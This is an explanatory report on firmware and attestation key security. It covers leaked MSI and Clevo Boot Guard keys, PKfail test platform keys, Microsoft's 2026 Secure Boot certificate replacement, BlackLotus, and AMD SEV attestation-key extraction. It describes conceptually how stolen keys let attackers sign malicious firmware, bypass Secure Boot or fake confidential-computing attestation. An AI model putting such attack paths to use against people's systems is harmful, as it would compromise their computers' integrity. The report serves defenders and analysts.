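Microsoft could stop trusting Nvidia's old driver certificates by updating Windows, which contains the rules about which keys to trust. In 2023 a ransomware group published private keys stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, and some of them matched a trust anchor that MSI had burned permanently into computers it had already sold. No update can make those computers reject the stolen keys. Nvidia's H100 probably also keeps its firmware anchor in read-only memory or fuses, so the MSI case is a better guide than the driver certificates to what would happen if someone stole a GPU vendor's firmware-signing key.

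### How Intel Boot Guard works

The keys were for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware before the processor runs it. This firmware, called UEFI (or BIOS, after its predecessor), is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. It prepares the hardware and then loads the operating system. Secure Boot, which keeps its keys in storage that updates can change, checks the operating system's loader but not the motherboard firmware.

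Two Intel engineers, Yao and Zimmer (2021), in *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain*, describe the sequence:

1. The processor loads the Authenticated Code Module (ACM), a small program that Intel wrote and signed. Microcode inside the processor checks the signature, using a hash of Intel's public key that is also inside the processor.
2. The ACM reads another hash from fuses in the chipset, the processor's companion chip. This is the hash of a public key that belongs to the computer's manufacturer. The ACM uses it to check the Key Manifest, a file in flash that the manufacturer signed with the matching root key.
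3. The Key Manifest contains the hash of a further public key of the manufacturer's. With this, the ACM checks the signature on the Boot Policy Manifest.
4. The Boot Policy Manifest contains the expected hash of the Initial Boot Block, the first part of the firmware. The ACM hashes the block, compares the two values and hands over control if they match.
5. The Initial Boot Block checks the rest of the firmware, by a method that the manufacturer chooses.

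The ACM checks only the first block because checking the whole firmware would take too long. Intel's key protects the program that does the checking, but the manufacturer's keys determine which firmware passes. As on the H100, the public key arrives with the signed material, so the ACM first checks the key itself:

hash(public key for the Key Manifest) = value in the fuses

The manufacturer has two keys so that it can replace the lower one. Żygowski explains in documentation proposed for coreboot, an open-source firmware project, that the owner of the root key can authorise new boot-policy keys by sending customers a newly signed Key Manifest. A manufacturer that lost only a boot-policy key could recover this way if its computers also stopped accepting the old manifest, whose signature would still be valid. A manufacturer that lost the root key would have no higher key to replace it with.

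### Why nobody can change the fused hash

Intel leaves some of the chipset's fuses blank for the computer manufacturer. The manufacturer burns the hash of its public key into them during production, according to the Intel white paper *Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022). Before shipping the computer, the manufacturer must also run a command that locks these settings.

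Writing to the fuses can't be undone because it sends a high current through tiny conductors in the chip and burns them out, according to PT SWARM's *Last barrier destroyed*.

Even without the lock, a manufacturer could therefore burn more fuses but never restore one. Suppose that the hash has 256 bits and that a burned fuse represents a 1. To switch to a new key, the manufacturer would have to restore a fuse wherever the old hash has a 1 and the new hash has a 0. By chance, this happens at about a quarter of the positions, or 64 of them. The probability that a new key's hash avoids it at every position is

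(3/4)²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻³²

so generating new keys until one fits is hopeless. Some chips have spare slots for the hash of a replacement key, but Yao and Zimmer describe a single read-only hash for Boot Guard.

The hash is permanent by design. If software could rewrite it, an attacker who had taken over the operating system could substitute the hash of their own key, and Boot Guard would then accept the attacker's firmware.

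### The theft from MSI

MSI, which makes laptops, motherboards and graphics cards, confirmed in early April 2023 that it had been hacked. A new ransomware group called Money Message claimed responsibility and demanded $4 million, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023). The group said it had 1.5 terabytes of data, including source code, firmware and databases, according to Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023). MSI did not pay, and the group began publishing the files.

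In early May the firmware-security company Binarly found private keys among the leaked files. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, its researchers Matrosov and Pagani (2025) later counted 27 image-signing keys, which affected 57 MSI products, and four Boot Guard keys, which affected 116. MSI had shared each Boot Guard key, which it could not replace, across an average of 29 products, compared with about two for each image-signing key, which it could replace.

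Published counts of the products that depend on the Boot Guard keys differ. Dark Reading and Help Net Security gave 116 in May 2023, but iTnews Asia's *MSI Boot Guard keys leaked* gave 166 in the same period. Both numbers come from Binarly. Its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys*, published in July 2023, gave 166, and Matrosov and Pagani went back to 116 two years later without explaining the change. The numbers differ by a single digit, so one may be a typing error, or Binarly may have counted products in two ways. The lower number is slightly better supported because it is more recent and comes with a count of keys.

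There was also confusion about whose keys these were. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, announced the leak of an "Intel OEM private key", which readers could easily mistake for one of Intel's own. The OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is the company that builds the computer. ServeTheHome's *Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023) includes Intel's statement to the website on 8 May that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard OEM keys and that these are not Intel signing keys.

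Intel's answer fits the design of Boot Guard. MSI's keys work only on computers whose fuses contain a matching hash. A thief with the key that signs the ACM could have done wider damage by replacing the checking program itself, potentially on computers from every manufacturer that uses Boot Guard.

Gehler and colleagues say Intel keeps the private keys for its own management-engine firmware in a hardware security module at a secured site, and changes them with each major generation. MSI's keys were among files that a ransomware group could copy. Kaspersky's *MSI leak* criticises keeping such keys on the same computers as the code that uses them, especially when the keys are hard to replace.

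### What the stolen keys allow

Someone with the Boot Guard keys can alter the firmware of an affected model and sign manifests to match, and the ACM's checks will pass. Binarly concluded that the leak made Boot Guard "completely ineffective" on those devices. Boot Guard still rejects firmware from people without the keys, but it can no longer distinguish MSI's firmware from that of an attacker who has them.

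Malicious firmware is useful to an attacker because it runs before the operating system and any security software. Kaspersky notes that it can bypass disk encryption and Secure Boot, and that it survives even if the owner replaces the hard drive.

The keys alone do not give an attacker access to a computer. The attacker must still write the altered firmware to the flash chip, which is normally protected against unauthorised changes. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025), about a later leak of the same kind of key, lists physical access and a flaw that lets software bypass the write protection as two ways to do this. Boot Guard is meant to limit the harm in these cases by refusing to start firmware that has been tampered with.

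MSI's leak was worse than a leak of Boot Guard keys alone because it also included the image-signing keys. Firmware signed with these keys can pass as a genuine MSI update, so an attacker may not need a flaw in the write protection to install it. On a product covered by both kinds of key, the altered firmware could pass the check at installation and again at every start-up. The attacker would still need administrator rights on the computer and, as Kaspersky points out, would have to run rather conspicuous update tools.

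One security specialist told Dark Reading that the threat to MSI devices was relatively low because an attacker would have to take many steps. Another expected incidents to continue for years. Both could be right, because the difficulty makes mass infection unlikely but would matter less to an attacker with one valuable target, especially an attacker who can handle the target's laptop before it is delivered.

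### Replacing the key that signs updates

MSI could, at least in principle, replace its image-signing keys. In the usual design that Yao and Zimmer describe, the installed firmware contains the public key that it uses to check the next update. The condition for installing version *n* + 1 is

Verify(public key in version *n*, hash(version *n* + 1), signature) = yes

and version *n* + 1 may contain a different public key. The manufacturer can therefore sign one last update with the old key and put a new public key inside it. Once the owner installs this update, the computer no longer accepts updates signed with the stolen key.

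The method can fail if the thief's update reaches a computer before the last update from MSI does. The thief can produce a valid signature for a malicious update, so the computer cannot tell it from MSI's. The malicious update can then install the thief's own public key and block MSI's updates from then on. The new key also does not stop an attacker who writes directly to the flash chip, because doing so bypasses the update check.

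Most importantly, somebody has to install the update on every computer, so a replaceable key helps only as far as the vendor can reach its customers. Kaspersky expected installation to take months or even years. In *Leak of MSI UEFI signing keys stokes fears*, goretsky quotes an Ars Technica article in which Matrosov said MSI lacked the automated patching of Dell or HP and could not revoke keys in the same way.

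Better distribution would not help with the Boot Guard root key. New firmware can contain a new Key Manifest, but the ACM will reject it unless it is signed with the key whose hash is in the fuses. Every genuine update for an affected computer must therefore include a Key Manifest signed with the stolen root key, so declaring that key invalid would stop MSI's own firmware from working along with the thief's.

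MSI can burn a different hash into new products, but the old key goes out of use only as people stop using the old computers. Kaspersky advised owners of affected machines to rely on other protection until then.

### The same keys on other makers' computers

Boot Guard keys had leaked before the MSI breach. In autumn 2022 a user called LCFCASD posted six gigabytes of firmware material on GitHub. Binarly links the material to LCFC, a manufacturer of Lenovo computers. Matrosov and Pagani say it is still unclear whether the leak was a mistake or an attack. The files included five Boot Guard private keys and one private key for a sensor controller's firmware. Together, the six keys affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

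Intel's statement about the MSI leak implies that every manufacturer generated its own keys. If so, products from three companies should not depend on the same set. But Binarly found a key from the 2022 leak on both Intel and Supermicro devices, and suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers. In a later document, Binarly said that Intel had distributed Boot Guard keys with its reference code, the sample firmware that manufacturers adapt, and that several manufacturers had used these keys in production. This doesn't necessarily contradict Intel's statement, since manufacturers may be responsible for generating their own keys and some may have shipped products with the sample ones.

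Supermicro told ServeTheHome on 9 May 2023 that its review so far had found its products were not affected. Two months later Binarly named Supermicro among the companies affected by both the MSI leak and the 2022 leak, and customers had no easy way to tell who was right.

The MSI files also contained a different key, which Binarly found on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. This key authorises the unlocking of debugging functions on certain Intel platforms, where it also signs the boot policy. Matrosov and Pagani count 14 affected devices. Some news reports listed these brands without making clear that the finding concerned this key and not MSI's Boot Guard keys. Binarly thought the key might be left over from pre-production work, in which case finished products should reject it, but did not rule out that they accept it.

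The next leak came from Clevo itself, which builds laptops that other companies sell under their own names. It included its Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download. Thierry Laurion reported this to Binarly in March 2025. According to slides by Matrosov and Pagani, the package contained manuals, internal tools, firmware images and two private keys, one for each Boot Guard manifest. Some of the files held the keys unencrypted.

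Binarly then searched its firmware collection for the matching public keys and found them in 15 images. Twelve were for Gigabyte laptops, one was for an XPG laptop, and two had no brand in their names. The newest dated from February 2025, a few weeks before the report. Gigabyte laptop buyers would have had little reason to follow news about Clevo's keys.

The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (October 2025), says Clevo had reportedly removed the package but had announced no remedy. Removing it would at most have limited further copying. Anyone who had already downloaded it still had the keys, and the laptops' fuses still held the old hash.

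Matrosov and Pagani searched their collection for all the leaked Boot Guard keys and found that the share of firmware using them peaked around 2023. Some firmware released in 2025 still used keys from the earlier leaks, as expected because the keys are fixed in fuses.

### What owners could do, and whether anyone has used the keys

Owners of affected computers could make it harder for an attacker to reach the flash chip, but they could not repair Boot Guard. Kaspersky advised them to download MSI's software only from its official website, typing the address by hand, and to avoid working from an administrator account. It told companies to block firmware-update tools on employees' computers. Binarly published rules for scanning firmware for the leaked keys, so organisations could at least find out which of their machines were affected.

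In slides for another talk, Matrosov and Pagani say that keeping firmware up to date is one of the few things owners can do. Updates fix flaws that might let an attacker write to the flash chip, but they don't change the fused hash. For a sensitive computer, the only complete remedy is to replace the motherboard or the whole machine with one whose fuses hold a different hash.

If a computer also measures each stage of start-up, an organisation could detect an attack by comparing the measured hashes with those of MSI's published firmware. A thief's firmware would have a different hash even if its signature were valid. This check works only if the code that takes the first measurement is intact.

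None of these accounts of the MSI and Clevo leaks describes an attack that used the keys. Binarly checked the firmware images on MSI's website for malicious changes and found none, which suggests that the intruders had not tampered with the firmware MSI gave its customers. The search did not cover computers already in use, where an attacker with the keys would be more likely to install malicious firmware. Tenable's *CVE-2025-11577* (2025) lists an estimated probability of 0.00017, or about 1 in 6,000, that the Clevo leak would be exploited in the next 30 days. But the system that produces this estimate is trained on attacks that somebody has noticed, and malicious firmware is hard to notice.

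Criminals could use Nvidia's driver keys almost immediately because they already had tools to sign. To use MSI's Boot Guard keys, an attacker must alter firmware for a particular model and have a way to write it to the flash chip. Most criminals can get what they want from a computer with less work, which probably explains the absence of known attacks better than any protection Boot Guard still provides.

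## Replacing Secure Boot keys on deployed PCs

MSI cannot change the Boot Guard key hashes fused into its computers, but signed updates can change the keys that UEFI Secure Boot uses to check the operating system's loader. Microsoft has been making such changes on Windows PCs and servers. Its 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired between June and October 2026, and by then most ordinary PCs had the replacements or were due to get them automatically. But the expired certificates still work unless a computer's owner has revoked them, and criminals can use old software signed under them to get past Secure Boot.

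### The four key stores

Secure Boot has four stores of keys and hashes. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes them as a hierarchy.

| Store | What it contains | Whose signature can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Key (PK) | One public key, normally the computer manufacturer's | The holder of the current platform key |
| Key Exchange Key (KEK) | Public keys of those who may edit the two stores below, usually Microsoft and sometimes the manufacturer | The holder of the platform key |
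| Signature database (db) | Certificates and hashes of software that may start | Anyone with a private key that matches an entry in KEK |
| Forbidden signatures (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of banned software | Anyone with a private key that matches an entry in KEK; in practice, mostly Microsoft |

To add or ban something, one of these parties signs the new entry and sends it to the firmware, which checks the signature before making the change. Someone who can open the firmware's setup menu can usually switch Secure Boot off or restore the factory keys without signing anything.

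At start-up, the firmware runs a boot program *p* only if

*p* matches an entry in db, and *p* matches no entry in dbx

A program matches a key store if the store contains either the program's hash or a certificate that verifies its signature. A match in dbx, the store of banned hashes and certificates, overrides any permission. One certificate in dbx can ban every program ever signed under it, while a hash bans only one program.

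### PKfail: test keys in finished products

In July 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of products had platform keys meant only for testing, a problem it called PKfail. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware that computer makers adapt, had generated most of the keys as examples. The makers should have replaced them before selling the products, and many of the certificates were named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". A CERT Coordination Center warning, *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), points out that no automatic check looked for such names.

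Someone then published one of the private keys on GitHub. According to an Ars Technica report quoted by Schneier (2024) in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, this person worked for several device manufacturers, and the file containing the key was encrypted with a four-character password, short enough to guess by trying every combination. Ars Technica dated the publication to December 2022, but Matrosov and Pagani (2024), in *PKfail*, say the repository appeared on 18 January 2023. Its owner deleted it in May 2023, and AMI had the remaining copies on GitHub taken down in June, but owners of the affected computers heard nothing about the leak for another year.

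A leaked platform key gives its holder control of all the stores below it. The holder can sign an update that adds their own key to KEK. With that key they can add their own certificate to db or alter the bans in dbx, and the firmware will then start whatever they sign. Binarly (2024) confirmed this on a Gigabyte computer. As with the Boot Guard keys, a leaked platform key helps only an attacker who already has access to the computer, in this case administrator rights.

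Binarly searched 80,000 firmware images, released over more than ten years, and found test keys in about 10% of them and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. Candid.Technology reports that the full count covered 22 different keys and almost 900 devices, with affected firmware released from May 2012 to June 2024. The key from GitHub was in 364 products, according to Matrosov and Pagani, from makers including Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Another test key was in 483 products. Binarly did not report finding that key's private half in public, but it was hardly a secret, because AMI probably supplied it to many customers.

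Binarly also set up a free service that checked uploaded firmware. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported test keys in 791 of 10,095 images (7.8%), from devices that included servers, cash machines, medical equipment and voting machines. (Pagani gives 8.5%, which is the ratio of affected images to clean ones.) By October 2025 the totals were 1,380 of 13,125, or 10.5%. These are not random samples, because people chose what to upload, but the shares are close to the figure from Binarly's own collection.

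The uploads also included 61 images with a test key that Insyde, another firmware supplier, had generated in 2011. Some of these images contained certificates from 2023 and 2024, so their makers were still preparing new firmware with a key that Binarly had thought only old devices used. A third supplier, Phoenix, told CERT/CC that at least one customer of every independent firmware vendor had failed to replace the test keys. A public vulnerability record from 2016 already covered the problem.

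Unlike MSI, these manufacturers could repair computers they had already sold. A firmware update can install a new platform key, and Microsoft and its partners published a tool that does the same. Binarly advised owners to check and replace the other three stores as well, since an attacker might already have changed them. Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest firmware no longer had the problem. Intel replied that it no longer supported the products, so their owners have to find and use the tool themselves. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware among 2025 releases, but this doesn't show how many older computers still have the leaked key.

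### What expired in 2026

Every Windows computer with Secure Boot originally had the same Microsoft certificates from 2011. Microsoft is replacing them because they are expiring as planned. It issued the replacements in 2023, three years before the first expiry date, but a company replacing a stolen key would have less time.

| 2011 certificate | Store | What Microsoft signs with its key | Expired | 2023 replacement |
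|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | KEK | Changes to db and dbx | 24 June 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | db | Other companies' boot loaders, and start-up firmware on add-in cards | 27 June 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot loaders; Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | db | The Windows boot loader | 19 October 2026 | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

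The new certificates last until 2038. Microsoft split the second one in two so that a computer can accept the firmware on an add-in card, such as a graphics card, without also accepting every third-party boot loader.

The expiry dates did not stop any computer from starting. Secure Boot does not enforce them, so a boot loader signed under an expired certificate still runs unless it is blocked in dbx, the security company ESET told The Hacker News (2026). The firmware seems not to enforce them for changes to the key stores either. One administrator found that virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V still accepted the new certificates into their KEK and db stores, even though their platform key certificate had expired in April 2014.

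A computer that misses the update therefore keeps working and getting ordinary Windows updates. According to Microsoft (2026), it stops receiving new versions of the boot manager (the program that loads Windows), new entries in db and new bans in dbx. It stays protected against known threats, but not against boot software found to be dangerous later. The cause appears to be that Microsoft will stop using the old keys, since firmware that ignores expiry dates would still accept their signatures. For the same reason, expiry would not protect against someone who had stolen those keys.

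### Why the new key goes in first

Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* (2025) sets out how Windows installs the new certificates. A task runs every 12 hours and works through four steps, moving to the next only when the last has succeeded:

1. It adds the new Windows certificate to db.
2. If db contains the old third-party certificate, it adds the two replacements.
3. It adds Microsoft's new key to KEK.
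4. It replaces the boot manager with one signed under the new Windows certificate.

Two more steps are still optional. The first adds the old Windows certificate to dbx, and the second stores a minimum version number for the boot manager.

Throughout the replacement, the boot manager on the disk must be signed with a certificate that is in db and not in dbx. The table shows how this rule applies to the Windows certificates and what would happen if the steps were done in the wrong order.

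| Situation | In db | In dbx | Boot manager signed under | Does Windows start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2011 | – | 2011 | Yes |
| New certificate added | 2011, 2023 | – | 2011 | Yes |
| Boot manager replaced | 2011, 2023 | – | 2023 | Yes |
| Old certificate banned | 2011, 2023 | 2011 | 2023 | Yes |
| Mistake: ban comes first | 2011 | 2011 | 2011 | No |
| Mistake: boot manager comes first | 2011 | – | 2023 | No |

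The change is safe because both certificates work for a period, but an attacker can use the old one throughout that time. After a theft, the vendor would have to choose between a long overlap, which gives the thief more time, and a short one, which leaves more customers with computers that won't start.

Microsoft could carry out the first two steps by itself, because its old KEK key can sign additions to db. The third step changes KEK, which only the manufacturer's platform key can authorise, so each manufacturer had to sign Microsoft's new key. *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* (RoySasabe, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes the error that appears when no such signature exists for a machine. The update stops there, and the administrator has to ask the manufacturer for help.

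If someone restores the factory keys after an update is complete, the new certificate may disappear from db while the new boot manager stays on the disk, and the computer won't start. Microsoft supplies a repair program that runs from a USB drive and puts the certificate back.

### Faulty firmware

The key stores belong to the firmware, so Windows can only submit a signed change and rely on the firmware to apply it properly, which some firmware fails to do. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) lists known problems with the BlackLotus fix, which involves the same stores. HP computers with a protection feature called Sure Start needed new firmware first. Microsoft blocked the changes on computers with Qualcomm's Arm firmware. VMware virtual machines with Secure Boot failed to start after the changes. Macs with Apple's T2 chip accept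 changes to these stores only through macOS updates, so Windows cannot make them.

Microsoft handled this variety by grouping computers that shared characteristics such as manufacturer, motherboard and firmware version. It tracked the update on machines that send it diagnostic data. Once a group had enough successes and no failures, Microsoft marked it "high confidence" and included it in the monthly Windows updates. The first such groups came in January 2026, about five months before the first certificate expired. For other machines, Microsoft advised organisations to test at least four of each type before going further.

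This is a sensible way to avoid breaking computers, but it works best for common models whose owners share data. By late June 2026, the update was on hold for some computers because of a known fault. Microsoft had blocked it on others because their hardware or firmware could not take it. Manufacturers had stopped supporting some of the blocked models, so those may never get a fix. Microsoft suggests replacing old machines that have faulty firmware.

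### BlackLotus and the cost of a ban

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that starts before the operating system. Its makers used genuine Windows boot managers with a known flaw, not a stolen signing key. The malware carried these boot managers with it and installed them in place of the corrected version. Microsoft had signed them years earlier and they were not blocked in dbx, so Secure Boot let them run. The attacker needs administrator rights or physical access.

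Microsoft published its first fix on 9 May 2023 and left it off by default. It initially tried to list the vulnerable boot managers and block them individually. In April 2024 it dropped this approach as less reliable and offered to block the 2011 Windows certificate instead, which covers every boot manager signed under it.

Long lists of banned hashes are a problem in themselves because dbx has limited space in flash memory. Binarly (2025) examined recent firmware from most manufacturers and found 7,157 different signed modules that at least one firmware image would accept. The average image accepted about 1,500, and a few accepted more than 4,000. A flaw in any one of these modules might let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. When Binarly found one such flaw in 2025, Microsoft had to add 14 hashes to dbx.

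The minimum version number avoids most of this growth. The new boot manager compares its own version with the number stored in the firmware and runs only if

boot manager's version ≥ stored minimum

Microsoft can then retire all earlier versions by raising one number. Several Linux distributions use a similar system called SBAT, which heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot* mentions among the changes that followed BlackLotus and an earlier flaw, BootHole. But the boot manager makes the comparison itself, so raising the number cannot stop old versions that lack the check. To block those, Microsoft still needs to ban the certificate.

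The certificate ban also blocks a lot of legitimate software. Recovery discs, installation USB drives and backup media with an old boot manager no longer start the computer. Owners are likely to discover this when something else has already gone wrong. The ban is stored in the firmware, so reformatting the disk doesn't lift it, but someone at the keyboard can switch off Secure Boot and restore the factory keys.

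Replacing keys is harder for organisations that start computers over a network, as Microsoft describes in separate guidance. The server sends a boot manager to each machine. Machines without the 2023 certificate reject the new boot manager, and machines with the ban reject the old one. The organisation therefore has to install the new certificate on every machine that uses the server, then switch the server to the new boot manager, and only then apply the ban, so one computer that cannot take the certificate can delay the process for all the others.

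Microsoft plans to eventually enforce the ban on all capable computers, with no way to opt out. It has promised at least six months' notice but had not set a date as of late August 2026. If it keeps that promise, enforcement cannot begin before late February 2027, more than three and a half years after the first fix.

Boot loaders from other companies have the same weakness. Many Linux distributions start through *shim*, a small Microsoft-signed program that checks the distribution's own software. In July 2026 ESET reported 11 old Microsoft-signed boot programs that let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. An attacker can copy one onto any computer that accepts Microsoft's third-party certificate, even if the computer doesn't run Linux. CERT/CC explains that companies had made their own versions of shim and failed to update them after others found flaws in the original. The old copies were added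 to the list for dbx only after ESET discovered them.

A ban also has to reach every machine. In July 2024 Microsoft added a group of vulnerable modules to its version of dbx, the Secure Boot revocation list, but the UEFI Forum, the industry body whose list other systems used, did not. According to Matrosov and Pagani, computers that did not get their list from Microsoft failed to block a publicly known bypass for about six months. Microsoft's list has since become the common source.

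### Where the replacement stands in late 2026

Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) still advised readers in November to check whether their PCs, servers and virtual machines had the 2023 certificates.

Home PCs are in the best position. Windows Latest (2026) reported that after the June 2026 update, the vast majority of supported consumer PCs were in the high-confidence groups, meaning they already had the certificates or would get them automatically. That count excludes PCs that are too old for support or for which Microsoft has no diagnostic data. Microsoft says customers are ultimately responsible for the update, even on computers that Microsoft manages.

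The figures for servers describe what manufacturers ship. Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) says that many server and virtual-machine versions built since 2024, and almost all those released in 2025, came with the 2023 certificates. All platforms that Microsoft has certified for Windows Server 2025 have them. Older servers do not get them automatically, so an administrator has to start the update on each one or set a policy that does. Because servers often stay in use for many years, most of the gaps are probably here. In late June, Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) said that "many" organisations and individuals had updated their PCs, servers and virtual machines and that others were close behind, which is too vague to turn into a percentage.

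The replies to RoySasabe's instructions suggest why servers lag. One administrator was the only IT worker for 106 computers and six servers at six sites, some of them 90 miles away, and could work on the servers only early on Sunday mornings. After reading the instructions, the administrator thought it might be best to turn Secure Boot off. Microsoft advises against that, because a computer with the old certificates is still safer than one without Secure Boot.

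Virtual machines also have firmware, which the virtualisation company supplies as software. Another reply quotes Broadcom, which owns VMware, as saying it had no automatic way to correct the platform key on affected virtual machines and was working on one with Microsoft. A fault that blocked the update on Hyper-V lasted until March 2026. In its rollout log, Microsoft (2026) dates its guidance for confidential virtual machines, the kind customers pair with an H100, to 13 May, six weeks before the first certificate expired.

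Microsoft's guidance on Linux is dated 24 June in the same log, three days before the third-party certificate expired. Existing Linux installations still start because the firmware continues to accept the signatures on their shims. If Microsoft signs the fix for the next serious shim flaw only under the 2023 certificate, a computer without that certificate will be unable to run the corrected version and will have to keep the flawed one. Computers that run only Linux get nothing from Windows Update, so their owners depend on the manufacturer's firmware updates, some of which arrive through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service.

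## Attestation keys extracted from AMD and Intel processors

The stolen keys described so far belonged to companies, and each worked on many computers. Processors that support attestation also contain secret keys that are unique to each chip. Researchers have extracted such keys from AMD and Intel server processors, in Intel's case with less than $1,000 of equipment. Someone with one of these keys can impersonate only one chip, but that is enough to deceive a customer who accepts a report from any genuine chip.

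### Why one chip's key can be enough

AMD and Intel sell server processors that encrypt the memory of a customer's programs so that the server's owner can't read it. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) protects whole virtual machines. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects parts of programs, called enclaves, and its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects virtual machines. An H100 GPU in confidential-computing mode relies on this kind of protection because the CPU has to shield the virtual machine that uses the GPU.

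The CPU proves its identity much as the H100 does, with a signed report and a chain of certificates that ends at the vendor's root. A customer who doesn't know in advance which server will run their program usually applies a rule like this:

accept the report if Verify(public key of chip *c*, hash(report), signature) = yes for some chip *c* that the vendor has certified

A thief with the vendor's root key could certify any number of nonexistent chips, whereas a thief with one chip's key can pose only as that chip. The vendor can revoke that chip's certificate without affecting any other, but until it does, reports from either thief satisfy the rule.

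The rule also lets attackers choose which chip to attack. They can buy a server, open it in their own laboratory and extract its key, without access to the data centre where the customer expects the program to run. The customer's security therefore depends on the most exposed chip that the vendor has certified.

### AMD's first endorsement keys

AMD introduced SEV in 2016. A small processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the encryption keys and runs its own firmware, which AMD signs. On early SEV chips this firmware proved its identity with a chip endorsement key (CEK). It computed the key from a secret *S* in the chip's fuses, using a key derivation function (KDF), which always gives the same key for the same input:

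CEK = KDF(*S*)

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert describe extracting the CEKs of three first-generation EPYC server processors. A flaw in how the secure processor checked firmware signatures let them load altered firmware that could read the secure processor's private memory. They confirmed the keys were genuine by making signatures that matched AMD's own certificates.

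AMD fixed the flaw, but its chips still accepted the older firmware, whose AMD signature remained valid. An attacker could therefore reinstall the old firmware on an updated server and extract the CEK. Anyone who had extracted a CEK before the update could also keep using it for the life of the chip, because *S* never changes.

With the CEK of any SEV processor, a dishonest cloud provider could run customers' virtual machines on ordinary servers and pass them off as protected. Buhren and colleagues suggest a commercial motive. Providers can save memory by storing one copy of data that several virtual machines share, but encryption prevents this. A provider that faked SEV could still save the memory while charging extra for the protection.

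An administrator at an honest provider could also misuse SEV's procedure for moving a running virtual machine to another server. The original server checks the destination's certificates and then encrypts the virtual machine's memory for it. An administrator with a stolen CEK could pose as the destination and decrypt that memory. This could work even if the original server's firmware had no flaws, because the CEK could come from a different machine. The customer's policy would have to allow such moves, but the researchers thought most policies would, since providers need them to balance loads and recover from failures.

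AMD confirmed that it could revoke the root key its chips use to check firmware and switch the chips to another. The chips would then refuse the flawed firmware. But a customer could not tell whether a particular server had made the switch, and any CEK already extracted would still work. The researchers gave AMD the keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the matching certificates, but any keys that other people had extracted would remain valid. The researchers also proposed that future chips derive the key from the firmware version as well as from *S*.

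### Keys that change with the firmware version

AMD used this idea in SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), introduced with its third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan. The new key is the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) worked out how the chip derives it.

Each part of the firmware has a security version number *v* between 0 and 255, which AMD can raise when it fixes a flaw. The boot code in the chip's read-only memory starts from a secret, *s*₂₅₅, that it computes from the fuses. It then applies a hash function *H* (SHA-384) over and over:

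*s*₂₅₄ = *H*(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = *H*(*s*₂₅₄), and so on down to *s*ᵥ

Firmware with version *v* thus receives a secret that the boot code has hashed 255 − *v* times. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in version 3 and extracts *s*₃, the result of 252 hashes. AMD then releases version 4, and updated chips give it *s*₄, the result of 251 hashes. Since *s*₃ = *H*(*s*₄), the attacker could compute *s*₄ from *s*₃ only by running the hash function backwards, which nobody can do in practice. The new firmware can still compute the old secret, and AMD allows this so that a server can attest under an older version if a customer needs it.

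SEV-SNP has eight of these version numbers, four of them in reserve. The others cover the boot loader, the secure processor's operating environment, the SEV firmware and the microcode, which is low-level code inside the CPU. When the chip has finished with one number, it puts eight zero bytes in front of the result and hashes it again to get the starting point for the next:

start of the next chain = *H*(00000000 ‖ *s*ᵥ)

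Without the zeros, this extra hash would give *s*ᵥ₋₁, the secret for the previous version of the same component. After processing the last number, the chip converts the result into the VCEK, so each combination of versions has its own key.

AMD runs a server that supplies a certificate for each chip and combination of versions. When AMD fixes a flaw, customers can set a higher minimum version and reject any certificate that names a lower one. This retires the old keys even though their certificates are still valid. AMD can keep the same root, and it doesn't need to know which chips attackers have compromised. However, any customer who doesn't raise the minimum will go on accepting the old keys. When AMD fixed a flaw in how its processors check microcode signatures, it told customers they could confirm the fix in the attestation report.

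The arrangement also gives AMD more secrets to protect. AMD must be able to compute the keys for future versions in order to certify them, and Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the vendor knows each chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. A thief who copied those secrets could impersonate many real chips without the root key.

The H100 is stricter because its attestation key depends on a measurement of the firmware itself, not only on a version number. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) says that a similar scheme on AMD's chips would catch altered firmware, but servers could no longer attest under older versions and AMD could not release several builds with the same version number.

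### Recovering the secret behind every version

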